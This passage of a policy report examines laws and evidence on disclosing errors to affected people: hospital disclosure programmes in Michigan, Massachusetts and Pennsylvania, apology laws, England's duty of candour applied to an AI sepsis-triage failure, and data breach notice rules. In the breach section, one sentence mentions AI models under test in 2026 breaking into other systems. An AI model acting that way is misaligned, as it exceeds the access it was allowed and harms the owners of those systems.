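In July 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began admitting fault and offering compensation for every open or new claim in which its investigation found an error. By February 2003 it had fully linked the programme to its patient safety work. Kachalia and colleagues examined 1,131 claims the system recorded between July 1995 and September 2007.

| Measure | Before | After |
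|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time from claim to resolution | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Liability costs per $1,000 of operating revenue, monthly average | $18.91 | $7.78 |
| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

The "after" figures for resolution time and paid claims start in July 2001, and the others start in February 2003. Most of the improvement was in lawsuits. The rate of claims that never became lawsuits also fell, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The average cost of a lawsuit dropped from about $406,000 to $228,000.

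These numbers don't establish that disclosure caused the fall. The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were declining across Michigan for much of the period. In 1994 the state had capped some kinds of damages and required patients to give six months' notice before suing. But the health system's actuaries had expected its claims rate to hold steady, and the actual rate was more than 25% lower. Total costs from 2003 to 2008 were about 39% below their forecast. Although a forecast is a weak substitute for a comparison hospital, these gaps make it less likely that the whole drop would have happened anyway.

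Michigan was also an unusually easy place to try this. It employed nearly all its doctors, insured them through its own company, and generally settled in the institution's name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the national database of malpractice payments. Doctors who have separate insurers and their own records to protect may be much harder to persuade to admit fault. The results also come from combining disclosure with an offer of money, so hospitals that disclose without offering anything may fare worse.

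The fall in paid claims is less clearly a good sign. The hospital promised to compensate patients for its errors, yet it paid fewer of them, and the share of closed claims that ended in payment fell from about 50% to 43%. Kachalia and colleagues suggest that better safety may have prevented injuries, that some patients may have wanted only honesty and an apology, and that lawyers may have been more willing to believe the hospital when it denied an error. They also acknowledge that the hospital may not have disclosed every error. They could not determine which explanations were right, partly because the hospital did not record whether a claim began with the patient or with its own disclosure.

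Staff kept reporting problems internally under the disclosure programme, although some people had feared they would stop once a report could lead to a conversation with the patient. They reported 2,660 incidents to risk management in fiscal year 2001 and 15,650 in fiscal year 2008. The programme probably didn't cause all of the increase, since reports had already risen from 360 to 2,622 in the two years to fiscal 2000.

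### The Massachusetts studies

*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) followed 989 events that went through CARe at six hospitals between 2013 and 2015. Only 5% led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit. In 60 of the events, the hospital had already received notice that the patient intended to sue, so disclosure is very unlikely to have given those patients the idea of suing.

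Duff-Brown (2017), a Stanford Medicine article on the study, reports that investigators found care had met the required standard in about three-quarters of the events, and that only 9% qualified for compensation. Most of the conversations were therefore not about errors. In 181 events, most of which did not qualify for compensation, the hospital waived bills or made a smaller gesture such as a meal voucher. Mello thinks the explanations reduced anger among patients who might otherwise have suspected negligence. This seems plausible, but the study did not compare these patients with similar patients who received no explanation.

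The median payment was $75,000. Duff-Brown compares this with a national median of about $225,000 for patients who won malpractice lawsuits in 2015. The comparison is not like-for-like, because lawsuits that patients win probably involve worse injuries. Some patients may also have accepted less than their claims were worth.

*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) included a control group, which the Michigan study lacked. It compared trends at four CARe hospitals with trends at similar hospitals that had no programme. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability trends did not worsen at any of them.

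Five years later, *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* (LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz, 2023) alleged three serious flaws in the statistics. Four of the original researchers argued in *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and colleagues, 2023) that the critics' preferred method did not suit the question and produced inaccurate results. They also said they had never intended a causal analysis. The critics welcomed that statement in *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023), but objected that the hospitals' data agreement kept outsiders from checking the results. The safest reading is that the four hospitals adopted disclosure without any visible financial disaster.

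Even flat costs would be surprising, because a hospital that discloses its errors could end up paying many patients who would never have sued. If negligence injures 1,000 patients and 30 of them sue, at a cost of $400,000 per lawsuit, the hospital spends $12 million. If it instead told all 1,000 and paid each of them $75,000, it would spend $75 million. To keep its costs flat, it could pay only 160 of them.

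Part of the explanation must be that many injuries are too slight to qualify for payment. Hospitals may also fail to detect most of the injuries, or disclose only some of those they find. Engstrom cites research suggesting that some organisations follow their programmes half-heartedly once researchers stop watching. A study of liability costs can't show whether a hospital treats everyone fairly at low cost or tells only a few of the people it should.

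The effect on safety is also uncertain. The CARe investigations led to some sensible changes, including radio tags for surgical sponges and a checklist for breech births, but Mello and colleagues did not measure whether injuries became rarer.

### Pennsylvania's written notices

Michigan and the Massachusetts hospitals adopted their programmes voluntarily, but Pennsylvania has required disclosure by law since 2002. Under the Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error Act, a hospital must give the patient written notice within seven days after a "serious event" happens or is discovered. If the patient cannot give consent, the notice goes to an adult relative. According to the text on FindLaw, the notice does not count as an admission of liability.

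An injury triggers disclosure, whoever or whatever caused it. Under state guidance in the Pennsylvania Bulletin, a death or unanticipated injury can be a serious event even if nobody made an error and nobody could have prevented it. The test is whether a reasonably prudent patient would have anticipated the injury. A hospital therefore can't justify silence by saying it has not yet decided whether anyone was at fault. However, a patient who receives the disclosure letter may still not know whether there was an error.

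Hospitals must also report to the state, and the threshold for doing so differs from the threshold for telling patients. The Patient Safety Authority's *Annual Report* describes Pennsylvania as the only state that requires reports of safety events, however minor. If a radiologist catches the software's mistake before the patient goes home, the hospital may therefore report the near miss to the state but never tell the patient.

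The penalties also differ. Failure to notify the patient violates the state's Health Care Facilities Act. But the penalty clause, as FindLaw reproduces it, adds a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to report to the state or to a licensing board, and does not mention the letter to the patient.

Painter and colleagues, cited by Miziara and Miziara, conducted the main study of how this rule affected lawsuits. It covered nearly 1.6 million patients admitted to the hospitals of UPMC, a large Pennsylvania health system, between May 2002 and June 2011. The hospitals disclosed 15,028 serious events and faced 1,302 malpractice claims. As disclosures increased, claims stayed between 0.62 and 1.03 per 1,000 admissions.

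The rule took effect at all the hospitals at once, so the study had no comparison group. Claims might have fallen if the hospitals had disclosed less, or risen for an unrelated reason. The study still makes a large wave of lawsuits look unlikely, because thousands of letters went out and no such wave followed.

Painter and colleagues matched 195 claims over events that hospitals had disclosed with 195 over events they had not. Claims over disclosed events brought 2.71 times as much compensation (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 4.72). The disclosure letters may have helped patients prove their cases. Hospitals may also have been more likely to disclose obvious errors, which would have cost more anyway. If the letters do explain part of the gap, hospitals have a financial reason to dislike them, and patients who were not told have probably been settling for too little.

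The number of letters also looks low. Hospitals sent them for fewer than 1% of admissions, whereas the estimates Engstrom cites imply preventable injuries in about 2.3%. Many of those injuries would be too minor to count as serious events, but Pennsylvania's definition of a serious event also includes unpreventable injuries.

Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that requiring disclosure is not enough to ensure that patients are told. The main American hospital accreditor has required hospitals to disclose unexpected outcomes since 2001, yet *Using Immersive Simulation to Engage Pediatric Residents in Difficult Conversations* reports that surveys suggest patients hear of few safety events. Giraldo, Sato and Castells (2017), in *The impact of incident disclosure behaviors on medical malpractice claims*, found that doctors in their sample of claims rarely disclosed or apologised for errors,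 and that disclosure did not increase between 2011 and 2013 despite efforts to encourage it. The sample probably understates how often doctors disclose errors, since patients who got a frank explanation may never have filed a claim.

### Laws that protect an apology

Apology laws prevent a patient's lawyer from quoting a doctor's apology at trial, but they do not require anyone to disclose an error. By 2019, thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had adopted such a law. Legislators hoped that patients who heard an apology would be less likely to sue.

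*“Sorry” Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) examines the effects of apology laws using eight years of claims data from a national malpractice insurer. The data covered about 9,000 physicians, 90% of those in one specialty in the United States. The laws made no substantial difference for physicians who regularly performed surgery. For the others, the laws left the number of claims unchanged but made each claim 46% more likely to become a lawsuit, and average payments more than doubled, according to a Vanderbilt University release on Newswise.

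The researchers' main explanation is that patients learn more from some apologies than from others. A patient with a sponge left inside them can tell that the surgeon made a mistake, but one whose illness gets worse usually can't tell whether a doctor overlooked a symptom until the doctor apologises. The law keeps that apology out of court, but the patient has still learned of an error they could sue over.

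The laws' wording may add to the problem. Only five of the 39 states protect a "full" apology, according to JD Supra's *Doctors, Don’t Expect a Partial ‘Sorry’ to Reduce Liability*. Most protect "I'm sorry this happened to you" but not an explanation of the error. A cautious doctor in such a state may express sympathy without explaining what went wrong, which patients can find insincere. BLG (2019), a law firm that summarised the study, notes that such an apology may make patients angrier. The researchers want states to repeal or improve the laws and hospitals to train doctors in how to apologise.

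The size of these effects is uncertain. About 4% of the physicians, roughly 360 people, faced a claim, and the researchers had to divide them between surgeons and others and between states with and without a law. Other studies have mixed results. *Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2020) links apology laws to 10–16% higher malpractice premiums. A study by Ho and Liu, included in the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, found payments 13% lower in states with such laws. It used the national database of malpractice payments, which leaves out claims that ended without payment and many that hospitals settled in their own names.

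McMichael and colleagues treat more lawsuits as a sign that apology laws failed, and the laws did fail to reduce litigation. But if the extra lawsuits came from patients who would otherwise never have known about a real error, the laws helped those patients. Software that misses a tumour is much more like an overlooked symptom than a sponge left inside a patient, so the patient would probably first learn of the error from the apology. A hospital that wants to avoid lawsuits would then have more reason to keep quiet about it.

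### Confidential safety reviews

Some laws protect a hospital's internal investigation from being used in a lawsuit. This may lead staff to speak more freely about errors, just as factories audited themselves more often when the law kept the results out of court.

Pennsylvania requires hospitals to notify patients of injuries but protects some of the hospitals' internal documents. Eckert Seamans' *Professional Liability Update* (2023) explains that Section 311(a) of the 2002 Act makes documents confidential if the hospital prepared them solely to comply with the Act and they arise from matters that its patient safety committee reviewed. The Act exempts the seven-day notice to patients from this confidentiality, so in principle the patient learns of the injury while the staff's discussion of it stays private.

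In practice, it is hard to tell which internal records are privileged. *Eroding Privileges* (Gajer and MacDonald, 2023) describes a case in which an administrator interviewed staff to find the underlying cause of an injury. A Pennsylvania appeals court held that the state law did not protect the interview notes. In an earlier case, *Boyle v. Main Line Health*, the same court protected two internal reports under a federal patient safety law. According to Weber Gallagher's *Pennsylvania Superior Court Affirms PSQIA Privilege Limits MCARE Protection in Boyle Decision*, a hospital can claim the federal protection for its deliberations and analysis without sending them to an outside safety organisation.

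A patient whose scan was misread could therefore learn the conclusion of a review without seeing all the evidence. The patient's lawyer could probably obtain the scan and the software's original output, because both existed before any review began. But if a later test showed that the software misses one in ten tumours of a certain kind, that result might be confidential. The patient could use it to judge whether the hospital should have known better than to rely on the software.

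### Telling a patient that AI was involved

American law has not settled whether a clinician must tell a patient that AI contributed to an error, and the answer may differ between states. Older disclosure rules cover AI errors, although they were not designed for them. If a missed tumour causes a serious event in Pennsylvania, the hospital must notify the patient whether the software, the radiologist or both missed it. But the injury triggers the duty to notify, and that duty does not expressly require the hospital to name the software, so a letter saying "your scan was misread" might well satisfy the law.

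Consent to the use of AI is a separate question, and lawyers have discussed it more. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the law professor Sara Gerke says that there is little case law and that informed consent does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI use in most cases. Doctors may have to disclose it if a patient asks directly or if the AI's role is material to a treatment decision. She favours having doctors explain more when the AI has more influence on treatment.

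Patients seem to want more than that. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, cite a survey in which 63% of American adults said it was very true that they would want to know about the use of AI in their care. The figure doesn't show how many would want to know about AI errors, though people would presumably be at least as interested in software that had already harmed them.

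A hospital could have incentives both to tell a patient that software was involved in an error and to leave it out. Naming the software shifts some of the blame to its developer, but it may also lead the patient to ask why the hospital bought it. In another survey that Mello, Char and Xu cite, 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI. The hospital also may not know how much the software contributed to the error. A radiologist who missed a tumour on a scan the software had marked "clear" may have looked less carefully because of the label, or might have missed it anyway.

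The case for naming the software is strongest in a hospital that already has a communication-and-resolution programme. According to Miziara and Miziara, patients want the hospital to tell them explicitly that an error happened, what it was, why it happened and how it will prevent another, and to apologise. If software missed a tumour, the hospital can't honestly explain why the error happened without mentioning the software. Explaining why the software failed is harder when its workings are opaque. The same problem arises under Britain's statutory duty to tell patients.

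The hospital may be unable to prevent another error. It can stop using the software or have a second radiologist check the scans, but only the developer can repair the model. Pennsylvania requires the medical facility that treated the patient to give notice, so a hospital could tell its own patient everything while patients at other hospitals heard nothing, even if the same software had missed their tumours too.

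## Britain's duty of candour and errors made with medical AI

English law requires more of hospitals than Pennsylvania's does. When an incident has caused a patient significant harm, or could, a National Health Service (NHS) hospital must tell the patient in person, apologise, and write to them with the results of any investigation. Each of the UK's four nations runs its own health service, and these rules apply only in England, although people often call the duty of candour British.

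The duty grew out of years of poor care at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. A public inquiry found that staff there feared for their jobs. Senior colleagues pressed those who did speak up to drop their concerns or leave, according to *How does law and policy support providers of NHS healthcare in England* (Assame, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026). In 2013 the inquiry's chairman, Robert Francis, recommended a legal duty to tell patients about harm. Section 81 of the *Care Act 2014* then required ministers to create one, which they did in Regulation 20 of a set of healthcare regulations. UK Parliament's *Review of the Duty of Candour in Health and Social Care* (2024) reports that the duty took effect in 2014 for NHS trusts, the public bodies that run NHS hospitals, and in 2015 for other health and social care providers.

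### What Regulation 20 requires

The trigger is a "notifiable safety incident". For an NHS trust, this is an unintended or unexpected incident during a patient's care that, in the reasonable opinion of a health professional, has caused or could cause death, severe harm, moderate harm or prolonged psychological harm. The full text, in CQC's *Regulations for service providers and managers*, defines the harms as follows:

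- Severe harm is a permanent loss of bodily or mental function, such as brain damage. It must relate directly to the incident and not to the natural course of the patient's illness.
- Moderate harm is significant but not permanent, and requires extra treatment such as an unplanned return to surgery, a longer stay or a transfer to intensive care.
- Prolonged psychological harm lasts, or will probably last, at least 28 days in a row.

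Like Pennsylvania's, the definition does not depend on fault.

Private clinics and care homes have a different list, which, unlike the NHS list, includes a shortened life expectancy. This could matter to the patient with the missed tumour if the delay has only worsened the patient's chance of survival. A private clinic would have to ask whether the delay appears to have shortened the patient's life expectancy. An NHS trust would have to ask whether the delay could cause death, and whether such a death would relate directly to the misread scan or to the natural course of the cancer. A trust that wanted to stay silent could blame the cancer. That seems a poor reading, since the misread scan left the cancer to run its course, but the wording does not rule it out.

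Once a trust becomes aware of a notifiable incident, it must do the following as soon as reasonably practicable:

1. Send at least one representative to tell the patient in person. If the patient has died, lacks capacity, or is under 16 and not competent to decide about their care, the representative tells whoever lawfully acts for them.
2. Give a true account, to the best of its knowledge, of all the facts it knows that day, and say what further enquiries it thinks appropriate.
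3. Apologise, which means expressing sorrow or regret.
4. Offer reasonable support.
5. Follow up in writing with the same facts, the results of any further enquiries and another apology.

If the patient declines to speak to the representative, the trust no longer has to write to them either, and need only record its attempts to speak to them. This rule is odd, because a person too upset to meet may still want the letter.

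English ministers made apologies compulsory under the duty of candour, although the judge in *Mata* had refused to order one because he thought a compelled apology would be insincere. Apologising adds little to a trust's legal risk, since under the Compensation Act 2006 an apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence. That protection does not cover the facts in the disclosure letter, which are what a patient's lawyer would want.

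### Enforcement and compliance

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, enforces the duty. Failing to notify the patient properly is a criminal offence punishable by a fine of up to £2,500. The CQC can prosecute without first issuing a warning and can also impose conditions on a provider or cancel its registration, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024).

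The first prosecution came in 2020, almost six years after the duty began. University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust admitted that it had failed to give a proper account and apology after a 91-year-old woman died following an endoscopy. The court ordered it to pay £12,565, of which £1,600 was the fine and nearly all the rest was prosecution costs.

Sums like these do little to deter concealment. If disclosure would lead to a claim costing £50,000, and getting caught would add £12,565, concealment is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above about 80%. A trust's actual incentive to conceal is weaker, because a national body, NHS Resolution, indemnifies trusts against negligence claims. Losing its registration would cost a trust far more, but the CQC is unlikely to close a hospital over a single failure to disclose.

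In 2024 the Department of Health and Social Care asked the public and the health sector how well the duty was working. Only 23% of respondents said that providers comply correctly when a notifiable incident occurs. The figure was 39% among health and care professionals, 31% among organisations, 4% among patients and 0% among family members. Some respondents described impersonal letters built from standard templates, which lends some support to the judge's view in *Mata* that a compelled apology is not a sincere one. Others said that staff feared admitting liability, or that senior managers had not backed staff who tried to follow the process.

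There were 261 responses, and people with a bad experience had more reason to send one. Many respondents also confused this duty, which falls on organisations, with the separate professional duty of individual doctors and nurses. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of how often trusts comply. Even so, most of the professionals, who had less cause for grievance than the patients, did not say that providers follow the law. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the NHS, also found cases of avoidable death in which providers had not followed the duty properly.

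Assame and colleagues reviewed 121 laws, policies and articles on how the NHS responds to harm, and concluded that an organisation's culture can matter more than the law. They also cite NHS Resolution research which found that people bring claims out of frustration when they get no open investigation or apology. This is consistent with the American experience, where hospitals that disclosed errors did not face a wave of lawsuits. The government has promised a final response to its review of the duty, but the patients' charity AvMA says in *Duty of candour* that it is still waiting for it.

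### The Public Office (Accountability) Bill

A much broader duty of candour is now before Parliament in the Public Office (Accountability) Bill. The bill is better known as the Hillsborough Law, after the football stadium where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool fans. An inquiry in 2012 found that the police had covered up their mistakes and blamed the supporters (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*).

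The Bill is well advanced but not yet law. The House of Commons approved it unanimously on July 14, 2026, and Lawless reported that the House of Lords would follow within weeks. But UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, the official record of its progress, showed it still in the Lords on November 26. The law reform charity JUSTICE has prepared a briefing dated December 2026 for the report stage, when the Lords debate amendments, according to JUSTICE's *The Public Office (Accountability) Bill*.

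The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would require public authorities and officials to act with "candour, transparency and frankness" and to assist official inquiries and investigations. It would also make it an offence to breach that duty or to mislead the public. JUSTICE objects that prosecutors would have to prove actual harm to convict anyone of misleading the public, which it thinks would weaken the deterrent. The government plans to extend the duty to investigations of serious healthcare incidents, including major reviews of maternity care, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*.

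The Bill's enforcement provisions would benefit patients mostly indirectly, because they concern what officials tell an investigator, whereas Regulation 20 requires the trust to speak to the patient. If a trust's managers knew that triage software had failed, the Bill would make it riskier for them to omit the failure from their evidence to an inquest, where the family would hear it. But the Bill would add little if nobody had connected the death with the software, because there might be no investigation.

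### A missed case of sepsis

In *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) describe an invented case based on documented weaknesses in real software. A 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feeling unwell, lethargic and slightly confused, with borderline vital signs. An AI triage system rates her at low risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so senior doctors see other patients first. Several hours later she goes into septic shock.

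Reviewers find that she takes beta-blockers, which slow the heart, and that the system relied heavily on a fast pulse as a sign of sepsis. The clinicians can't establish why the system discounted her confusion. The developer declines to reveal how it weighs symptoms.

In this story the trust finds out that the software played a part, but a real trust might not. Staff would notice the septic shock but might blame the infection, since sepsis can worsen quickly without anyone making a mistake, and never look again at the triage score. There might also be no record of anyone disagreeing with the score, because a doctor who defers to the software has no disagreement to report. Ibrahim and Hudson cite a study in which pathologists working under time pressure abandoned their own correct assessments for wrong ones suggested by AI.

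The duty starts only when the trust becomes aware of an incident. A trust that never compares its triage scores with patients' later outcomes can therefore remain unaware, and it has the same incentive not to check as the hospital that never audits its scans. Checking also requires records. Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, suggest that a report on an AI error should include the input data, the software version, its output, the clinician's response and whether anyone overrode the system. If the trust had not saved the score and the data behind it, the review in this example could have established little.

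The harm threshold is easier to meet. A transfer to intensive care counts as extra treatment, so the incident qualifies as moderate harm even if the woman recovers fully. The incident must also be unintended *or* unexpected, and it was unintended because nobody meant her to wait for hours with sepsis. It therefore meets this test even if the developer's documents state that the system misses 15% of sepsis cases, which the trust might cite to argue that the miss was not "unexpected".

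By the time of the written follow-up, a truthful account could include these facts:

- Software rated her as low risk, and staff saw other patients first because of that rating.
- No senior doctor checked the rating against her confusion.
- Her tablets probably hid a warning sign on which the software depends.
- The trust does not know why the software discounted her confusion, and the developer has refused to explain.
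- The trust is checking whether the software missed sepsis in other patients on the same tablets.

This would probably satisfy Regulation 20, which requires the trust to give the facts it knows, not a complete explanation. The regulation also seems to require the trust to mention the software. A Pennsylvania hospital might be allowed to say only "your scan was misread", but an English trust that knows software misread the scan would be leaving out a fact about the incident if it said the same.

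### Can anyone explain an opaque system's error?

Ibrahim and Hudson accept that the duty does not require certainty, but they argue that clinicians owe patients reasons as well as facts, and that some AI systems make it impossible to give those reasons. They distinguish not yet knowing why something went wrong, which is common in medicine, from using a system whose design prevents anyone from finding out. The second kind of ignorance is avoidable, because someone chose to build the system that way and someone else chose to buy it.

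They think a meaningful explanation consists of the clinical features that drove the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and how reliable the system is for similar patients. They don't expect a doctor to explain the mathematics of a neural network. They argue that using a high-risk system should be presumed unethical if it foreseeably prevents clinicians from giving a meaningful explanation. They would also require developers to supply the tools for investigating an error afterwards.

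The obvious objection is that the opaque system may be more accurate. Suppose it misses 5 of every 100 sepsis cases and an explainable one misses 8. Choosing the explainable system would allow better explanations, but three more in every 100 patients with sepsis would go untreated. Ibrahim and Hudson reply that medicine also depends on accountability and trust, and that the need for an explanation grows with the risk to the patient. But accuracy also matters more as the risk grows, so this reply doesn't settle which system an emergency department should buy. They concede that a very accurate opaque system may sometimes be worth using.

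They also argue that people, unlike opaque software, can answer questions about their decisions. A triage nurse can say why she thought the confusion was unimportant, but she may be reconstructing her reasons afterwards, and may sincerely believe one that had little to do with what she did.

Software can produce reconstructions too. The methods SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a particular output by building a simpler approximation of the model. Ibrahim and Hudson warn that these estimates can be unstable or misrepresent the model. A trust that relied on such an estimate to tell the woman "the software ignored your confusion because of your age" might be telling her something untrue, so it would do better to present the explanation as an estimate.

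The cause of an error need not be inside the model. Hospitals already investigate harm without knowing exactly what each clinician was thinking. *Dealing with complications in interventional radiology* (Oseni, Chun and colleagues, 2024) sorts contributing causes into human, technical, system, education, patient, device and medication factors, and attributes most harm to failures of process rather than to a single person. In the sepsis case, the causes might include a rule that let a low score delay a senior review, staff who had not learned that beta-blockers could mislead the software, and a purchasing contract that gave the trust no right to investigate. The trust could explain all of these to the patient and change them.

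Some failures of the software itself can also be detected without examining the model's inner workings. Kumar and Blaivas (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, note that models trained on images from one manufacturer's machines often lose accuracy on another's. A hospital can discover this by comparing error rates between machines. In the sepsis case, the trust could re-enter the woman's data, once with a faster pulse and once without the confusion, to see whether the score changed. It could also check past records for how often the system missed sepsis in patients on beta-blockers. These checks would supply the first and third parts of Ibrahim and Hudson's explanation, at least roughly. The trust would need access to the version of the software it was using that day, so a developer's refusal to allow testing is a bigger obstacle than the opacity of the model.

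These methods work best when errors follow a pattern. If the trust reran the case and checked its records but found nothing unusual about the woman, it could say only that the software misses some patients, that she was one of them, and that the trust had decided to rely on it anyway. Many patients would find this explanation unsatisfying, but it is honest and places responsibility on the trust's decision, which someone there can be asked to defend.

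### Whether staff feel able to explain

Someone still has to tell the patient about an error made with medical AI. Between February and May 2026, Popa and colleagues surveyed 109 people in a university healthcare network in Timișoara, Romania, including 33 physicians, 27 nurses, and smaller groups of managers, lawyers and IT staff. On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents rated their ability to explain, document and report an AI-related error to patients and to their institution. They also took a 20-question test on who is responsible for such errors and what the law requires afterwards.

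Legal and compliance staff were the most confident, averaging 3.8, and nurses were the least, averaging 2.8. The average test score was 11.6 out of 20. People who knew more tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect correlation), or 0.41 after adjusting for their jobs. Those who had witnessed an AI error or near miss had an average confidence of 3.4, compared with 2.9 for those who had not. Only 36% had received any training on AI errors.

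The survey can't show that training would make staff more confident, because Popa and colleagues measured knowledge and confidence at the same time, and confident people may take more interest in the rules. The respondents were volunteers from one network, and only 11 of them were legal or compliance staff. The confidence score also combines talking to patients with reporting to the institution, although a nurse might find the second much easier. Nobody observed an actual disclosure, and a lawyer who can confidently explain the liability rules may still be bad at explaining an error to a frightened patient.

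Even so, if the gap between lawyers and nurses also exists in England, it suggests a practical difficulty for trusts there. Regulation 20 requires a conversation in person but lets the trust choose who represents it. After an AI error, the trust could send a doctor the patient already knows and someone who has examined the software's records, so that neither has to guess at what the other knows.

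## Data breach notices

A hospital can tell a patient about a failure in person, but a company that loses control of ten million customer records has to write to its customers. Legislators have required companies to do this for more than twenty years. Because states adopted these laws at different times, economists have been able to test whether telling people about a failure reduces the harm it causes.

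Breach notice laws cover few AI errors. EU law defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. An AI system can cause one by showing one customer's records to another, or by breaking into someone else's systems, as models under test did in 2026. But software that misreads a scan does not breach anyone's security, so these laws would not require anyone to notify a patient whose tumour it missed.

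### From California to fifty states

In April 2002 an intruder got into payroll records covering about 265,000 California state employees, including the state's own legislators. Weeks passed before anyone told them. That year the legislature passed SB 1386, which took effect in July 2003. It requires businesses and state agencies to tell California residents when an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, or has probably done so. Joe Simitian, one of the bill's authors, wanted people to be able to protect themselves and wanted database owners to have a reason to improve their security, according to Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*

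For a time, only Californians had a legal right to be notified of data breaches. In autumn 2004, the data broker ChoicePoint found that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. In February 2005 it wrote to about 35,000 Californians. It contacted people in other states only after a public outcry, bringing the eventual total to 163,000. Eight states adopted notification laws that year and nineteen more in 2006. By 2018 all fifty states had one, though Congress has never passed a general federal law.

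The affected person's home state determines which law applies. An Oregon retailer that loses the records of Californian customers must follow California's rules in notifying them, so a national company may have to comply with dozens of laws after a single breach.

The laws differ most in what triggers a notice. In some states, a company must send notices once it has reason to believe that someone acquired the data. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* explains that most states now let the company skip the notices if it investigates and reasonably concludes that harm is unlikely. New Jersey requires the company to keep a written record of that conclusion for five years, but a record in the company's own files is a weak check on a company that wants to avoid sending notices.

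Most states also exempt encrypted data, which a thief can't read without the key. Some of those exemptions did not address cases where the thief also takes the key, and many states have since specified that the exemption does not apply in such cases.

California and Massachusetts take opposite approaches to what a breach notice should say. Since 2016, California has required notices to use set headings covering what happened and what the recipient can do. Massachusetts forbids companies to tell recipients how the breach occurred or how many people it affected, apparently to avoid alarming them. Recipients there have less information for deciding whether to worry.

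Penalties in the early laws were often small. Romanosky and colleagues report that in 2009 the maximum civil penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas, $25,000 in Connecticut and Idaho, and $500,000 in Florida, while many states set no maximum. If disclosure would cost a company $1 million, and getting caught concealing the breach would add a $500,000 penalty to that cost, concealment is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 67%. With a $10,000 penalty, the chance would have to be above 99%. Arizona has since raised its maximum to $500,000, and state attorneys general can also sue under general consumer protection laws, so the deterrent is stronger than the 2009 penalties alone.

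### The European rule

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, organizations must normally report a breach to the national data protection authority (Article 33), but must notify the people affected only as an exception (Article 34).

| Feature | US state laws | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Affected residents; in many states also the attorney general or credit reporting agencies | The data protection authority; affected people only in serious cases |
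| Data covered | Usually a name plus something a thief can use, such as a licence or card number | Any personal data |
| Harm threshold for telling people | None in some states, likely harm in most | A likely high risk to their rights and freedoms |
| Deadline | "Without unreasonable delay", or a fixed limit such as 45 or 60 days | 72 hours for the authority where feasible; "without undue delay" for people |
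| Maximum penalty | Varies by state | €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

California had no fixed deadline until January 2026, when it began requiring companies to write within 30 days.

Seventy-two hours is too short for most investigations, so Article 33 lets a company report what it knows and send the rest in stages. The company doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but it must keep a record of every breach. If a clinic emails a list of appointment times to the wrong hospital, which deletes it at once, the clinic probably only has to record the breach. If a thief publishes patients' HIV results, the clinic must report the breach and tell the patients.

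The clinic must tell patients in plain language about the breach, its likely consequences, what the clinic is doing about it, and whom to contact. It can skip the messages if the data was encrypted or if the clinic has since removed the high risk. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead, which is one way to reach people when it is hard to find everyone a failure affected.

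The clinic first judges the risk, as a company in New Jersey does. But the authority learns of many breaches that the clinic considers too minor to tell patients about, and it can order the clinic to tell them anyway. The report to the regulator is therefore a check on the clinic's decision not to tell patients. A report to an authority without this power does not directly help the people affected.

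Neither system does much to protect companies that disclose a breach. Germany is an exception, since its data protection act requires a company's consent before authorities can use its breach notification to fine it. In Alabama, information that companies mark as confidential in their reports to the attorney general is exempt from public records requests. This keeps it from journalists, but the attorney general can still use it against the company.

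### When one company holds another's data

When a hospital stores patient records with a cloud company, California and the EU divide the duty to report a breach in much the same way. The cloud company must tell the hospital, immediately after discovering the breach in California and "without undue delay" in the EU. The hospital must then tell the authority and the patients as the law requires. The GDPR calls the hospital the controller, because it decides how and why to use the data, and the cloud company the processor.

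Under this arrangement, the organisation that finds the problem must report it to the organisation that has the addresses, which then writes to the people affected. This would also suit the misread scans. A developer that discovered a flaw in its software would have to tell every hospital using it, and each hospital would have to tell its own patients. Pennsylvania's rule for medical injuries does not require notice to be passed on in this way.

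Notice can also be delayed each time it passes from one organization to the next. European regulators treat a hospital as "aware" of a breach at its cloud company once the company has told it, so the hospital's 72-hour reporting period may begin weeks after the company found the intruder. The company would be breaking the law by waiting, but the patients would still get their letters late.

### Proposed changes in the EU

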